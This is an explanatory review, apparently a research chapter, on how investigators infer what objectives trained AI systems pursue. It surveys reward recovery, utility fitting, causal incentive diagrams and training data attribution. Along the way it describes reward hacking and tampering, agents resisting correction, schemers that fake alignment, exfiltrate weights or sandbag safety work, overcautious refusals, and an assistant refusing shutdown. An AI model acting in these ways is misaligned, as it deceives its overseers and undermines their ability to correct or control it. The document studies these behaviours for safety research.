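*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares samples from a model before and after training on human feedback, and recovers a reward that explains the change. The method needs only these samples, which don't have to be sorted by a chosen property.

Each comparison uses one answer from the trained model and four from the earlier one, all to the same prompt. A separate network with 98 million parameters scores the five answers and is trained to pick out the trained model's answer. The probability it gives to an answer is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over the five. The quality of the recovery levelled off at about 50,000 comparisons.

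To test this step, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B with five known reward models and recovered a reward each time. The rank correlation between the recovered and the known reward was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two rewards agreed on which of two answers was better in 84% to 88% of cases. The researchers also trained the earlier model afresh on each recovered reward. When GPT-4 compared the new model's answers with those of the original trained model, the new model won 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean that GPT-4 favoured neither. A model trained simply to imitate the original's answers won 38.5% of the time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward network, did slightly better than the recovered reward, at 49.6%. An explicit reward is therefore not needed to copy the model, but it gives investigators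 something they can analyse.

In its last step, the reward network computes the score as a weighted sum of its internal activations. Beigi and colleagues train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite these activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Because the score is a weighted sum, it then splits into one contribution per active feature.

They next look for the features behind reward hacking. They average each feature's contribution over perhaps 100 to 500 answers known to have exploited the reward, and flag the feature if this average is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual contribution. Some features in a large dictionary will pass this test by chance, so they also draw 1,000 random sets of answers of the same size, count how often a random set scores as high, and correct for the number of features tested.

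In a model that had learned to write overlong answers, this method flagged 22 features. GPT-4o labelled them from the texts that activated them most, and the labels fell into four groups: verbosity, restatement, needless caveats and padding. In an overcautious model, the method flagged 19 features, which concerned stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases. The combined contribution of the flagged features could also be used to detect hacking. Across three kinds of hacking, it ranked a hacked answer above a normal one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the reward used in training and 58% to 79% for simple rules such as counting words.

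Beigi and colleagues tried four repairs:

- retraining the model on the recovered reward without the flagged features
- retraining it with a penalty for those features
- retraining it with a cap on their total contribution
- sampling 16 answers to each prompt and fine-tuning the model on the best one that made little use of them.

The penalty worked best overall. It cut the overcautious model's refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. With the best existing method in the comparison, the model still refused 14.5% of harmless requests.

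These are strong results for known kinds of hacking. The paper concedes that the method's need for hacked examples limits its use against kinds nobody has anticipated. It also says the method doesn't need to recover the exact training reward, only one that explains the change in behaviour. This goal is weaker than it sounds, because any change in behaviour can be explained by some reward.

### Why such a reward always exists

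Training on human feedback measures its penalty for changed behaviour against a reference model, which is the version from before this stage. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) for the reference model's probability. For each prompt, training tries to maximise the average, over the model's own answers, of

R(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

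π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the reward:

R(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this into the first expression gives β log Z(x) minus β times the average of log(π(y|x) / π*(y|x)). That average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so no policy can do better than π*.

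Conversely, any policy π that gives no answer the reference model π₀ would never give is optimal for the implicit reward β log(π/π₀), however the policy came about. With this reward, Z(x) is 1 and the formula for the best policy gives π itself. Adding a term that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the best policy, since it changes the reward of every answer to that prompt by the same amount. Beigi and colleagues prove that their contrastive method determines the reward up to exactly such a term.

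For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference model gives each half the time, and the trained model gives the first 80% of the time. With β = 1, the implicit rewards are log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. Rewards of 5.47 and 4.08, each 5 higher, would fit equally well. The scale depends on β, as it does for a Boltzmann-rational agent. With β = 0.1, the difference between the two rewards would be a tenth as large.

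*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the existence of such a reward implies little. It studies supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers and receives no reward. The paper proves that this too is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, and recovers a reward for each token by comparing the finished model with a checkpoint from halfway through its training. In a sum about overtime pay, the recovered reward dropped at the digit where the researchers had changed 1.2 to 2.2. Further training on this reward also improved the models' answers. The reward is useful information about what the model learned from its examples, but nobody had trained the model to maximise it.

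### What more an objective requires

An implicit reward resembles the trivial reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which an agent earns for doing exactly what its policy prescribes. If errors in the training data gave a model a habit of misspelling "receive", its implicit reward would favour the misspelling, but we would not conclude that the model was trying to misspell the word.

The implicit reward also depends on the choice of reference model. In the example above, suppose the reference model had given the first answer 90% of the time instead of half the time. The implicit rewards would then be log(0.8/0.9) = −0.12 and log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69, which favour the second answer, even though the trained model still gives the first one four times as often. The reward measures the difference between the two models, so any aim that the reference model already had, and that training did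 not change, would not appear in it.

A recovered reward is better evidence of an objective if it is much simpler than the policy it explains. The raw ratio of probabilities is not simpler, since computing it requires both full models. The 98-million-parameter network in *IR³* does better, because it summarises a change in a model about seventy times its size. The reward should also correctly predict the model's behaviour in new situations where rival rewards predict something different. If a reward for long answers explains a model's behaviour, the model should keep padding its answers even when this clearly makes them worse.

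Neither recovery study shows whether its method can find the objective a model learned, because both used the training reward as the correct answer. That is reasonable for checking whether a method works at all, but a good method should return a different result when the learned objective differs from the training reward. For the CoinRun agent, it should return "go right" and not "get the coin". A convincing test would use a language model known to have learned an objective other than its training reward.

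### Fitting a utility function to choices

Another approach is to give a model pairs of outcomes and see which it chooses. Since both outcomes appear in the same prompt, the unknown prompt-only term doesn't affect the comparison. Unlike the implicit reward, this approach can fail to yield a reward function, because the model's choices may not fit any single ranking.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid striking the Earth. They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes, asked which state of the world they would prefer, and required "A" or "B" as the answer. They showed each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

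They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time. The fit is informative because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and the Thurstonian model has only 1,000 numbers with which to account for them.

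A utility function fitted the preferences of more capable models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Their utilities for gambles also came closer to the average utility of the possible results, as expected utility theory requires. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some of the values were disturbing, such as fitted utilities implying that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the paper notes that the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

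### Order, wording and more than one ranking

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the rankings depended on how they asked the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered the spelling and punctuation, rephrased them, renamed the options and put long software logs before them. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the rankings stayed highly correlated across all these changes.

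The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was labelled A. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model always answers "A" when it is indifferent, and they average over the two orders, which improves the fit. The example partly supports them, since the effect appears near the point where the preference switches from the car to the money. But a fixed bias towards "A" would produce the same pattern by overriding a small preference, so the model may have had a weak preference rather than none.

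In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) question whether a model's choices reflect a single ranking. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, potential victims of a car accident, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If every item has one score and choices vary only through noise of the same kind for every item, a model that picks i over j and j over k at least half the time must pick i over k at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, and their choices remained significantly intransitive when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did.

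This does not quite refute the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering*, which can also break the rule because it lets some outcomes be noisier than others. But that model cannot produce a cycle, and Chawla and colleagues found some. Asked who should be sacrificed, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. Differences in the questions may explain part of the conflict with the earlier result, since fifty similar dilemmas are harder to rank consistently than outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid. The models were also mostly small. Needing several rankings to explain a model's answers does not necessarily mean the model has several sets of values, since some models needed three or more for questions about city populations, where only one ranking is correct.

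### Do the rankings predict action?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the utility fitting on seven newer models. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so the coherence is not limited to models from 2025. They then tested whether the models would do better work for an outcome they preferred.

Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from either the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. Judges compared an entry written for a top-third outcome with one written for a bottom-third outcome, without knowing which was which. Across 8,400 pairs of prompts, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of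 the time, with a confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the models were already doing their best, and whether the judges could see differences in quality, by adding an appeal for effort to some prompts. Those entries won 76.8% of the time. Entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached, so the stated consequences had some effect. A model trained to work equally hard for every ordinary request would also produce these results, even if it had real preferences between the outcomes. The experiment therefore counts against treating the rankings as goals that govern all of a model's work, but it does not show that the rankings reflect no real preferences.

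A more direct test is to make models carry out the tasks they choose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) did this with 20 models and found stable preferences, for instance for technical work over real estate and for well-written prompts. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a version of this method in which the model sees two tasks, names one on the first line and must then complete it. Choosing a task and then doing it is closer to ordinary behaviour than ranking outcomes such as asteroid strikes, but it is still weak evidence of what a model will do once it is at work.

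Evidence on that point is mixed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict choices in the final round of several games, where there was no later round to plan for. In every game, every model earned more for itself than its answers implied. *Value Leakage* (2026) points the other way, reporting that when a long task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. This is compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's result if a model's preferences affect whether it keeps going more than how well it writes.

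## What objectives does a training setup favour?

Investigators can also reason forwards, from a training setup to the objectives it is likely to produce. A developer can do this before paying for the training. One approach is to draw the setup as a causal diagram and work out which parts of it a reward-maximising agent would gain by influencing. Another is to work out which motivations would gain control of the system's behaviour as training went on.

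### The path test

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. Square nodes represent the agent's decisions. Diamonds represent utilities, the quantities whose sum the agent tries to maximise. Round nodes, called chance nodes, represent everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node means the node it comes from can directly affect that node. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

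*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses these diagrams to work out which variables an agent would want to influence as a means to its utility. In the test, the agent makes its best decision, with all its usual effects except that some variable X takes the value it would have had under a different decision. If this changes the expected utility, the agent has an incentive to control X, which the paper calls an instrumental control incentive.

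Suppose a coding agent can damage the program that scores its work. It gets a reward of 8 if it does the work properly and 10 if it does half the work and damages the scorer, so the second option is its best decision. With an intact scorer, the same half-finished work would get only 5, so the agent has an incentive to control the scorer.

This calculation needs numbers, which investigators rarely have, but the arrows alone are often enough to rule an incentive out. *Agent Incentives* proves that, in a problem with a single decision, an incentive to control X is possible if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to a utility. "Possible" here means that some choice of numbers would create the incentive. The real numbers may not, so a diagram cannot show that the incentive exists or how strong it is.

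### Tampering with the reward model

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) applies the test to an agent that can affect how its own reward is computed. An agent hacks its reward when it exploits a flaw in the reward function. Reward tampering is the narrower case in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward.

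Consider an agent that keeps learning while people update its reward model. A small diagram of one step has four nodes:

- A₁, the agent's action, which is a decision
- S₂, the state of the world afterwards, which is a chance node
- Θ₂, the reward model's parameters afterwards, which is also a chance node
- R₂, the score that a reward model with parameters Θ₂ gives to S₂, which is a utility.

The designers want the agent to earn reward by changing the world, along the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂. But the agent may also gain through the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, by changing the reward model, either by editing its parameters or by influencing the people who supply feedback. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws the feedback as a separate node between the action and the later reward. When earlier AI systems help people to give feedback, as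 in recursive reward modelling, the paper includes those systems in the process that generates it.

People have to see what an agent did before they can judge it, so even legitimate influence follows a causal path from the agent's actions to people's judgments. Manipulation follows the same path, so the definition of tampering has to depend on conditions the designers have in mind, such as the agent not changing the reward model's code.

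The 2021 paper illustrates the problem with a grid world in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there. Two parameters, each +1 or −1, set the reward for a rock and for a diamond, and at the start they wrongly give rocks the higher reward. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects both parameters. If the agent steps on a parameter's tile, that parameter changes sign. An ordinary reward-maximising agent does best by setting both parameters to +1 and pushing both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

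One redesign makes the agent evaluate future states with its current reward model, which has parameters Θ₁. R₂ then depends on S₂ and Θ₁, and the arrow from Θ₂ to R₂ disappears. The agent can't change Θ₁, because Θ₁ is already fixed when the agent acts.

The redesign removes the incentive to tamper for more reward, but it creates an incentive to resist correction when there is a second action. If the agent will follow the updated reward model when it chooses A₂, there is a path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, where the original model still scores R₃. An agent that plans for this has an incentive to make its later actions serve its present objective, so it may try to prevent updates. In the grid world, it avoids both the user and the tiles and goes on collecting rocks.

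To remove this path too, designers can make the agent choose each action as if it would always use its current reward model, even though it won't. Such an agent neither seeks nor avoids updates to that model. In the grid world, it leaves the tiles alone, does not avoid the user's correction, and collects diamonds as intended.

Another option is to make the reward depend directly on what the user wants, which the agent cannot change, and to have the agent treat feedback as evidence of what that is. This agent goes to the user first, to learn which objects to collect. But its designers have to specify how feedback relates to what people want, and if they get this wrong, the agent may ignore a valid correction. The agent also has an incentive to gather more information, which could lead it to interrogate the user by force.

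Everitt and colleagues state the assumptions behind each result. One is that the reward model affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption would fail if, for example, other people could inspect the model, because the agent might gain by changing the model to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

### From incentives to a trained network

These results concern agents that maximise reward, and the 2021 paper says it addresses only outer alignment. The 2019 paper acknowledges that the agent's utility is "a kind of fiction" once training stops, but argues that this utility still predicts behaviour because the network acts as if it were optimising the reward it had in training. The CoinRun agent is a counterexample. A diagram of its training would show a path from its moves through the coin to its reward, but when the coin was moved, the agent ran past it.

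The analysis can also go wrong if the diagram is ambiguous. A content recommender rewarded for clicks may gain by changing its users' opinions, since some opinions make clicks easier to predict. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the users' original opinions. In the new diagram, no path leads through the users' changed opinions to the reward.

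Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, point out that whether the redesign works depends on how developers build the separate model. Suppose the developers train it on past users, whose opinions had already changed in response to recommendations. If people reacted to recommendations differently, the model's predictions would differ, and the recommender would learn to show different posts. The recommender would therefore be adapting to its own effect on people, which the redesign was supposed to prevent. The diagram is the same however the developers build the model.

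Kenton and colleagues also discuss an actor-critic system, the type used in the CoinRun experiments. One diagram of this system labels only the critic as an agent. Applied to that diagram, the path test implies that the system has no incentive to influence the world or its reward, although in practice it tries to influence both.

### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* proposes to derive the diagram from experiments instead of assuming it. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

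In the paper's example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

The diagram has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable that determines how it depends on its causes. The mechanism is p for the position, q for getting the cheese, and the mouse's decision rule for the choice. If an experimenter moves the cheese on one occasion, the mouse has no chance to adapt. An intervention on the mechanism q changes it on every occasion, say to 0.1, and lets the mouse learn. The mouse then does better by choosing left, so it changes its rule, which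 shows that the rule responds to where the cheese tends to be.

The discovery algorithm repeats this kind of test:

1. For every pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold all the others fixed, change one and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow.
2. For each arrow from one mechanism to another, make the first mechanism's ordinary variable stop affecting anything else, and repeat the test. If the response remains, the system may value that variable for its own sake. The mouse stops responding to p once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so position is only a means.
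3. Make the ordinary variable of the responding mechanism stop affecting anything else. A real decision rule stops responding, since the decision no longer matters.
4. Where an arrow passes both of these checks, label the variable at its start a utility and the variable at its end a decision. Decisions and utilities that these arrows connect belong to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that experimenters can make each variable depend on its causes in any way they choose. The procedure can fail when an assumption doesn't hold. For example, it treats a person and a robot with the same utility as a single agent. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the experimenter leaves out what the system values but includes the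 things that directly cause it, the procedure labels those causes as the utility.

For a large trained model, the greatest obstacle is that it has stopped learning. A thermostat does not adapt if someone converts the heater into a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They likewise count a reinforcement learning policy together with its training as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy by itself.

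The method takes a lot of computation because, after each change to a mechanism, the investigator has to retrain the system until learning converges and then observe it many times to measure the new policy. Even the mouse example has six variables, which make 30 ordered pairs to test, and a pair may need testing under many settings of the other variables. With a language model, each of these measurements could require another full training run. Each run would also produce a new network, so the experiment would show what the training process adapts to, and only indirectly what the original network pursues.

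### Which motivations survive training?

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a less formal way to reason about the networks that training produces. In this model, a cognitive pattern is any computation in the system that affects its actions, from a habit of closing brackets to a long-term plan. A pattern's influence is how differently the system would act without it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to well-rewarded actions, so a pattern is fit if the behaviour it causes leads training to give it more influence.

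Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a reward model's score. They draw a causal graph that runs from the agent's actions to its reward, then to a pattern's influence once the agent is in use, and then to the effects of that influence. To judge a motivation, they find its aim on the graph and ask whether pursuing that aim would increase the motivation's influence. For instance, a desire for a high number in the reward log gains influence if passing tests is the best way to raise that number. Editing the log would not increase the desire's influence if the training algorithm takes the reward from somewhere else.

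Suppose one of the tests is wrong, so that a program passes only if it gives an incorrect answer. An agent that only wants to write correct code loses reward on this test, but agents with several other kinds of motivation do not.

A reward-seeker passes the test to get the reward. Mallen and Shlegeris count it among the fitness-seekers, a wider family of systems that pursue influence in deployment or a close cause of it. They think fitness-seekers are somewhat likely to keep following whatever incentives they face after training, which would make them easier to control than some alternatives.

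A schemer passes the test because it has a goal it can pursue only after deployment, such as making paperclips in the long run. Hubinger and colleagues called this strategy deceptive alignment. Power helps with almost any long-term goal, so a schemer would probably try to gain power once deployed. Its fitness may still be imperfect, because it might risk its position by copying its weights out of the company or doing safety research badly on purpose, or it might mistake a trap for a real opportunity and get caught.

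The third possibility is a mixture of narrower drives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge. One drive might be to pass any test, including a wrong one, and another might be to write the sort of code that the reward model likes. None of them needs to involve reward, deployment or a long-term plan, but together they can earn the maximum reward. If developers use only a few kinds of reward function, one drive for each might be enough. But narrow drives help little with an unfamiliar task. If an agent already knows what would earn reward there, training will strengthen the more general motivation that uses this knowledge.

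The term "reward-seeking" is sometimes used more broadly. In 2026 work on measuring it, OpenAI applies the term to any model that adapts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards, even if approval is only a means to something else. This would include a schemer that pleases its grader to get deployed.

Developers can make training favour the intended motivation more by correcting the test or changing the instructions. For example, they can tell the agent during training that it may pass tests by any means, so that passing a flawed test is compatible with following instructions. Rewarding the agent for its methods instead of its results makes caring about results less useful, but it does not reduce the advantage of scheming, because a schemer will do whatever gets it deployed.

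Testing before release also affects which motivations survive. Developers could credibly offer an agent high reward for doing something harmful or useless, which Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test. A reward-seeker accepts, so its developers can detect and retrain it. A competent schemer and an agent with the intended motivation both refuse. Honest tests can therefore remove reward-seekers but leave schemers in place. If developers train against their own tests, they may also teach the model to recognise tests, which Mallen and Shlegeris think happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

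### What implicit priors add

When several motivations are equally fit, other influences must determine which one training produces. Mallen and Shlegeris call these influences implicit priors, by analogy with Bayesian inference. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for changed behaviour involves a similar trade-off between answers. Under the best policy, the odds of one answer against another equal their odds before training multiplied by e^(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the difference in their rewards and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, an answer that was 1,000 times less likely than another needs a reward 6.9 higher to become equally likely. If the rewards are equal, the odds stay the same.

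Several such influences may matter:

- Pretraining gives a model habits that reinforcement learning may never change. Many models probably finish training without some profitable kinds of reward hacking because they never tried them.
- A single general goal may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of drives. This favours fitness-seekers and schemers.
- A vast number of long-term goals would lead to scheming, while far fewer goals make a fitness-seeker. A reader of the post objected that such counts mean little without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. The objection is a good one, since a count gives probabilities only if the goals are about equally likely.
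- A reward-seeker does not have to work out why reward is useful, so it may reach its decisions faster than a schemer. Narrow drives may be faster still.
- A schemer that does nothing in training except pursue reward may lose the rest of its motivation through disuse and become a reward-seeker.
- The intended motivation may start with an advantage if developers describe it to the model clearly and often.

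These influences favour different motivations, and Mallen and Shlegeris do not assign them weights. They also expect training to stop well short of perfectly fit behaviour, so a less fit motivation with a strong prior, including the intended one, could still have a lot of influence.

### Must a trained system want reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a system trained to maximise reward will not necessarily end up wanting reward. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. Reward does not automatically create this preference, because in training it strengthens the computations that led to it. If an agent gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to pick it up. Training strengthens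 thoughts about reward only if the agent already has them and acts on them.

Turner argues that training selects for high reward, as is usually said, but just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies it, such as running right in CoinRun. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people have other aims. Turner adds that an agent that cares about clearing rubbish has a reason not to press its own reward button, because doing so would train it to care about the button instead.

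This shows that reward-seeking is not inevitable, and Mallen and Shlegeris likewise treat it as one possibility among several. But this is a weaker reason to think that reward-seeking is unlikely in today's language models. Turner's argument about selection works best when reward always coincides with completing the task. If a test is wrong, an action can earn reward without completing the task, and across many tasks with different flaws, a high score may be the main thing that the rewarded actions have in common. Turner acknowledges that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward, and that the essay does not analyse agents that begin as pretrained language models. Such models have read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner has since accepted this point.

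*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy mathematical model to study how varied training tasks affect reward-seeking reasoning. In the model, this reasoning can dominate after training even if it was very rare before, provided the training is diverse enough. The diversity required grows roughly as a power of how rare the reasoning was at first. This supports the idea that more diverse training favours reward-seeking, but we can't infer from a toy model how much diversity it would take in a real system. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

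### Where the selection model stops

In a comment on Mallen and Shlegeris's post, Oliver Habryka objected that it leaves out reflection, which he expects to be among the main influences on the motivations of powerful AI systems. A system that can think about its own motives might notice that they conflict and settle on an aim that training never rewarded. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that long reasoning could lead to preferences with little connection to what training selected, and add that if many copies of a system share a written memory, the notes that spread most successfully could also change what the copies pursue. Their account is therefore likely to be more reliable for systems that rarely reflect at length or share memory.

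The order of events in training can matter too. If an agent tries a crude form of cheating early on and gets a penalty, it may never discover a subtler form that would have earned reward. The causal graph represents a typical episode, so it doesn't include this history.

Training may also change a system's beliefs instead of its motives. When an honest agent loses reward on the wrong test, it might come to believe that developers want it to write whatever passes, rather than come to care less about what they want. Both changes produce the same code, but only an agent with the false belief would stop writing it if someone convinced it that the developers wanted something else. Armstrong and Mindermann identified this ambiguity between goals and mistakes in behaviour, and here it remains even with a complete description of the training.

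An analysis of a training setup can therefore rank hypotheses about the learned objective, but it cannot measure the objective of a particular network. Two runs of the same setup can produce networks with different objectives, and an analysis of the setup alone would give the same answer for both.

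## Can an objective be traced to training data?

Training data attribution tries to identify which training examples made a finished network behave as it does. An example's influence is how differently the network would behave if that example had been missing from the data or had counted for more. The direct way to measure this is to change the data and train the network again, but doing so for every example would take far too much computation. Researchers therefore estimate the influence from the finished network and retrain only to check their estimates.

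### Influence functions

The standard estimate, the influence function, comes from statistics. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and f(θ) for a number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as the log probability of a particular answer. Let L(z, θ) be the training loss on example z, which is low when the model predicts z well. The influence of z on f is

I_f(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

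The symbol ∇ denotes a gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes. The formula has three factors:

- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the example's loss. It points in the direction that raises the loss on z fastest, and the minus sign reverses it, because training lowers the loss.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the curvature matrix H, which contains the second derivatives of the average loss over all the training data. Where the loss curves steeply, the rest of the data hold the parameters in place and one example can move them only a little. Where it is flat, the example moves them further.
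- ∇f(θ) is the gradient of the behaviour. It converts the change in the parameters into a change in f.

Multiplying the influence of a training example z by a small weight ε estimates the effect of giving z that much extra weight. With N training examples, ε = 1/N corresponds to adding a copy of z, and ε = −1/N to removing one.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, which is its guess at a number, and its loss is half the squared error. After training on nine numbers that average 4, its guess is 4. For a new example of 14, the gradient of the loss is 4 − 14 = −10. The curvature and the gradient of the guess are both 1, so the influence is 10. The formula predicts that adding the example will raise the guess by 10/9, or about 1.1. Retraining with the example included raises it by 1, from 4 to 5. The estimate is slightly too high because it extrapolates from the effect of a tiny change in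 the example's weight.

The formula is harder to apply to a large language model. For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have 52 billion rows and 52 billion columns. The formula also assumes that training reached a unique minimum of the loss, which doesn't happen in large networks. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) replaced H with an approximation that has no negative curvature, and added a small constant to each diagonal entry to make it invertible. They then used EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller matrices. Methods that need less computation leave out the curvature and compare only the two gradients.

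The replacement also changes what the score estimates, which is now the effect of nudging the finished network towards an example while penalising other changes to its outputs and parameters. Grosse and colleagues expect this local estimate to miss large reorganisations of the network during training.

### A model that did not want to be shut down

In one test by Grosse and colleagues, a user told an AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refused, writing that it enjoyed living and learning. The researchers looked for the pretraining passages that most influenced this answer in models of different sizes.

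In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with the exchange but had little to do with its meaning. One was about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". In a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages shared few words with the exchange but had a similar theme. The most influential was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. Another described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

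The researchers concluded that such role-playing comes mainly from imitating similar behaviour in the training data, not from sophisticated planning. This is evidence against reading the answer as a considered plan to survive, but it does not rule out a learned objective. A model could pick up from stories the idea that AI systems want to survive, then act on it elsewhere. The study was also limited because the answer came from a fine-tuned assistant, while the influence scores covered only a fraction of the pretraining text and none of the fine-tuning data.

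### Checking the scores by retraining

Later studies test influence scores by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining the model. Many use emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad behaviour, such as wrong medical advice or reward hacking, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 45% of test questions. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the fifth scored as most influential lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth scored as least influential raised it to almost 55%. The influence scores are therefore informative, but no small group of examples was responsible for the misalignment, and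 training on a random 5% of the data produced the full effect.

The examples that mattered also differed between models. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. The influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but Paulo and colleagues found no convincing explanation for their influence.

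Influence functions are known to favour training examples that happen to share words with the answer under study. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing f from the probability of one answer to the strength of a pattern in the network's internal activity that represents a concept such as "evil". This worked better than the ordinary method on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. A rough version, which only checks how strongly each training example activates the pattern, took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions.

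Both studies used datasets that researchers had deliberately made harmful. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied a fault that nobody had planted. During DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, OLMo 2 learned to comply with some harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The researchers averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the new, compliant answers and the old refusals. They then looked for training pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers differed in a similar way.

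In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with an objectionable request and the rejected answer refused. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels on top-ranked pairs cut it by 78%. Attribution here found a fault in the training objective, because the data rewarded behaviour the developers wanted to prevent. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that unintended behaviours are common in leading models and that researchers can often trace them to identifiable features of the data.

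### Behaviours that survive filtering

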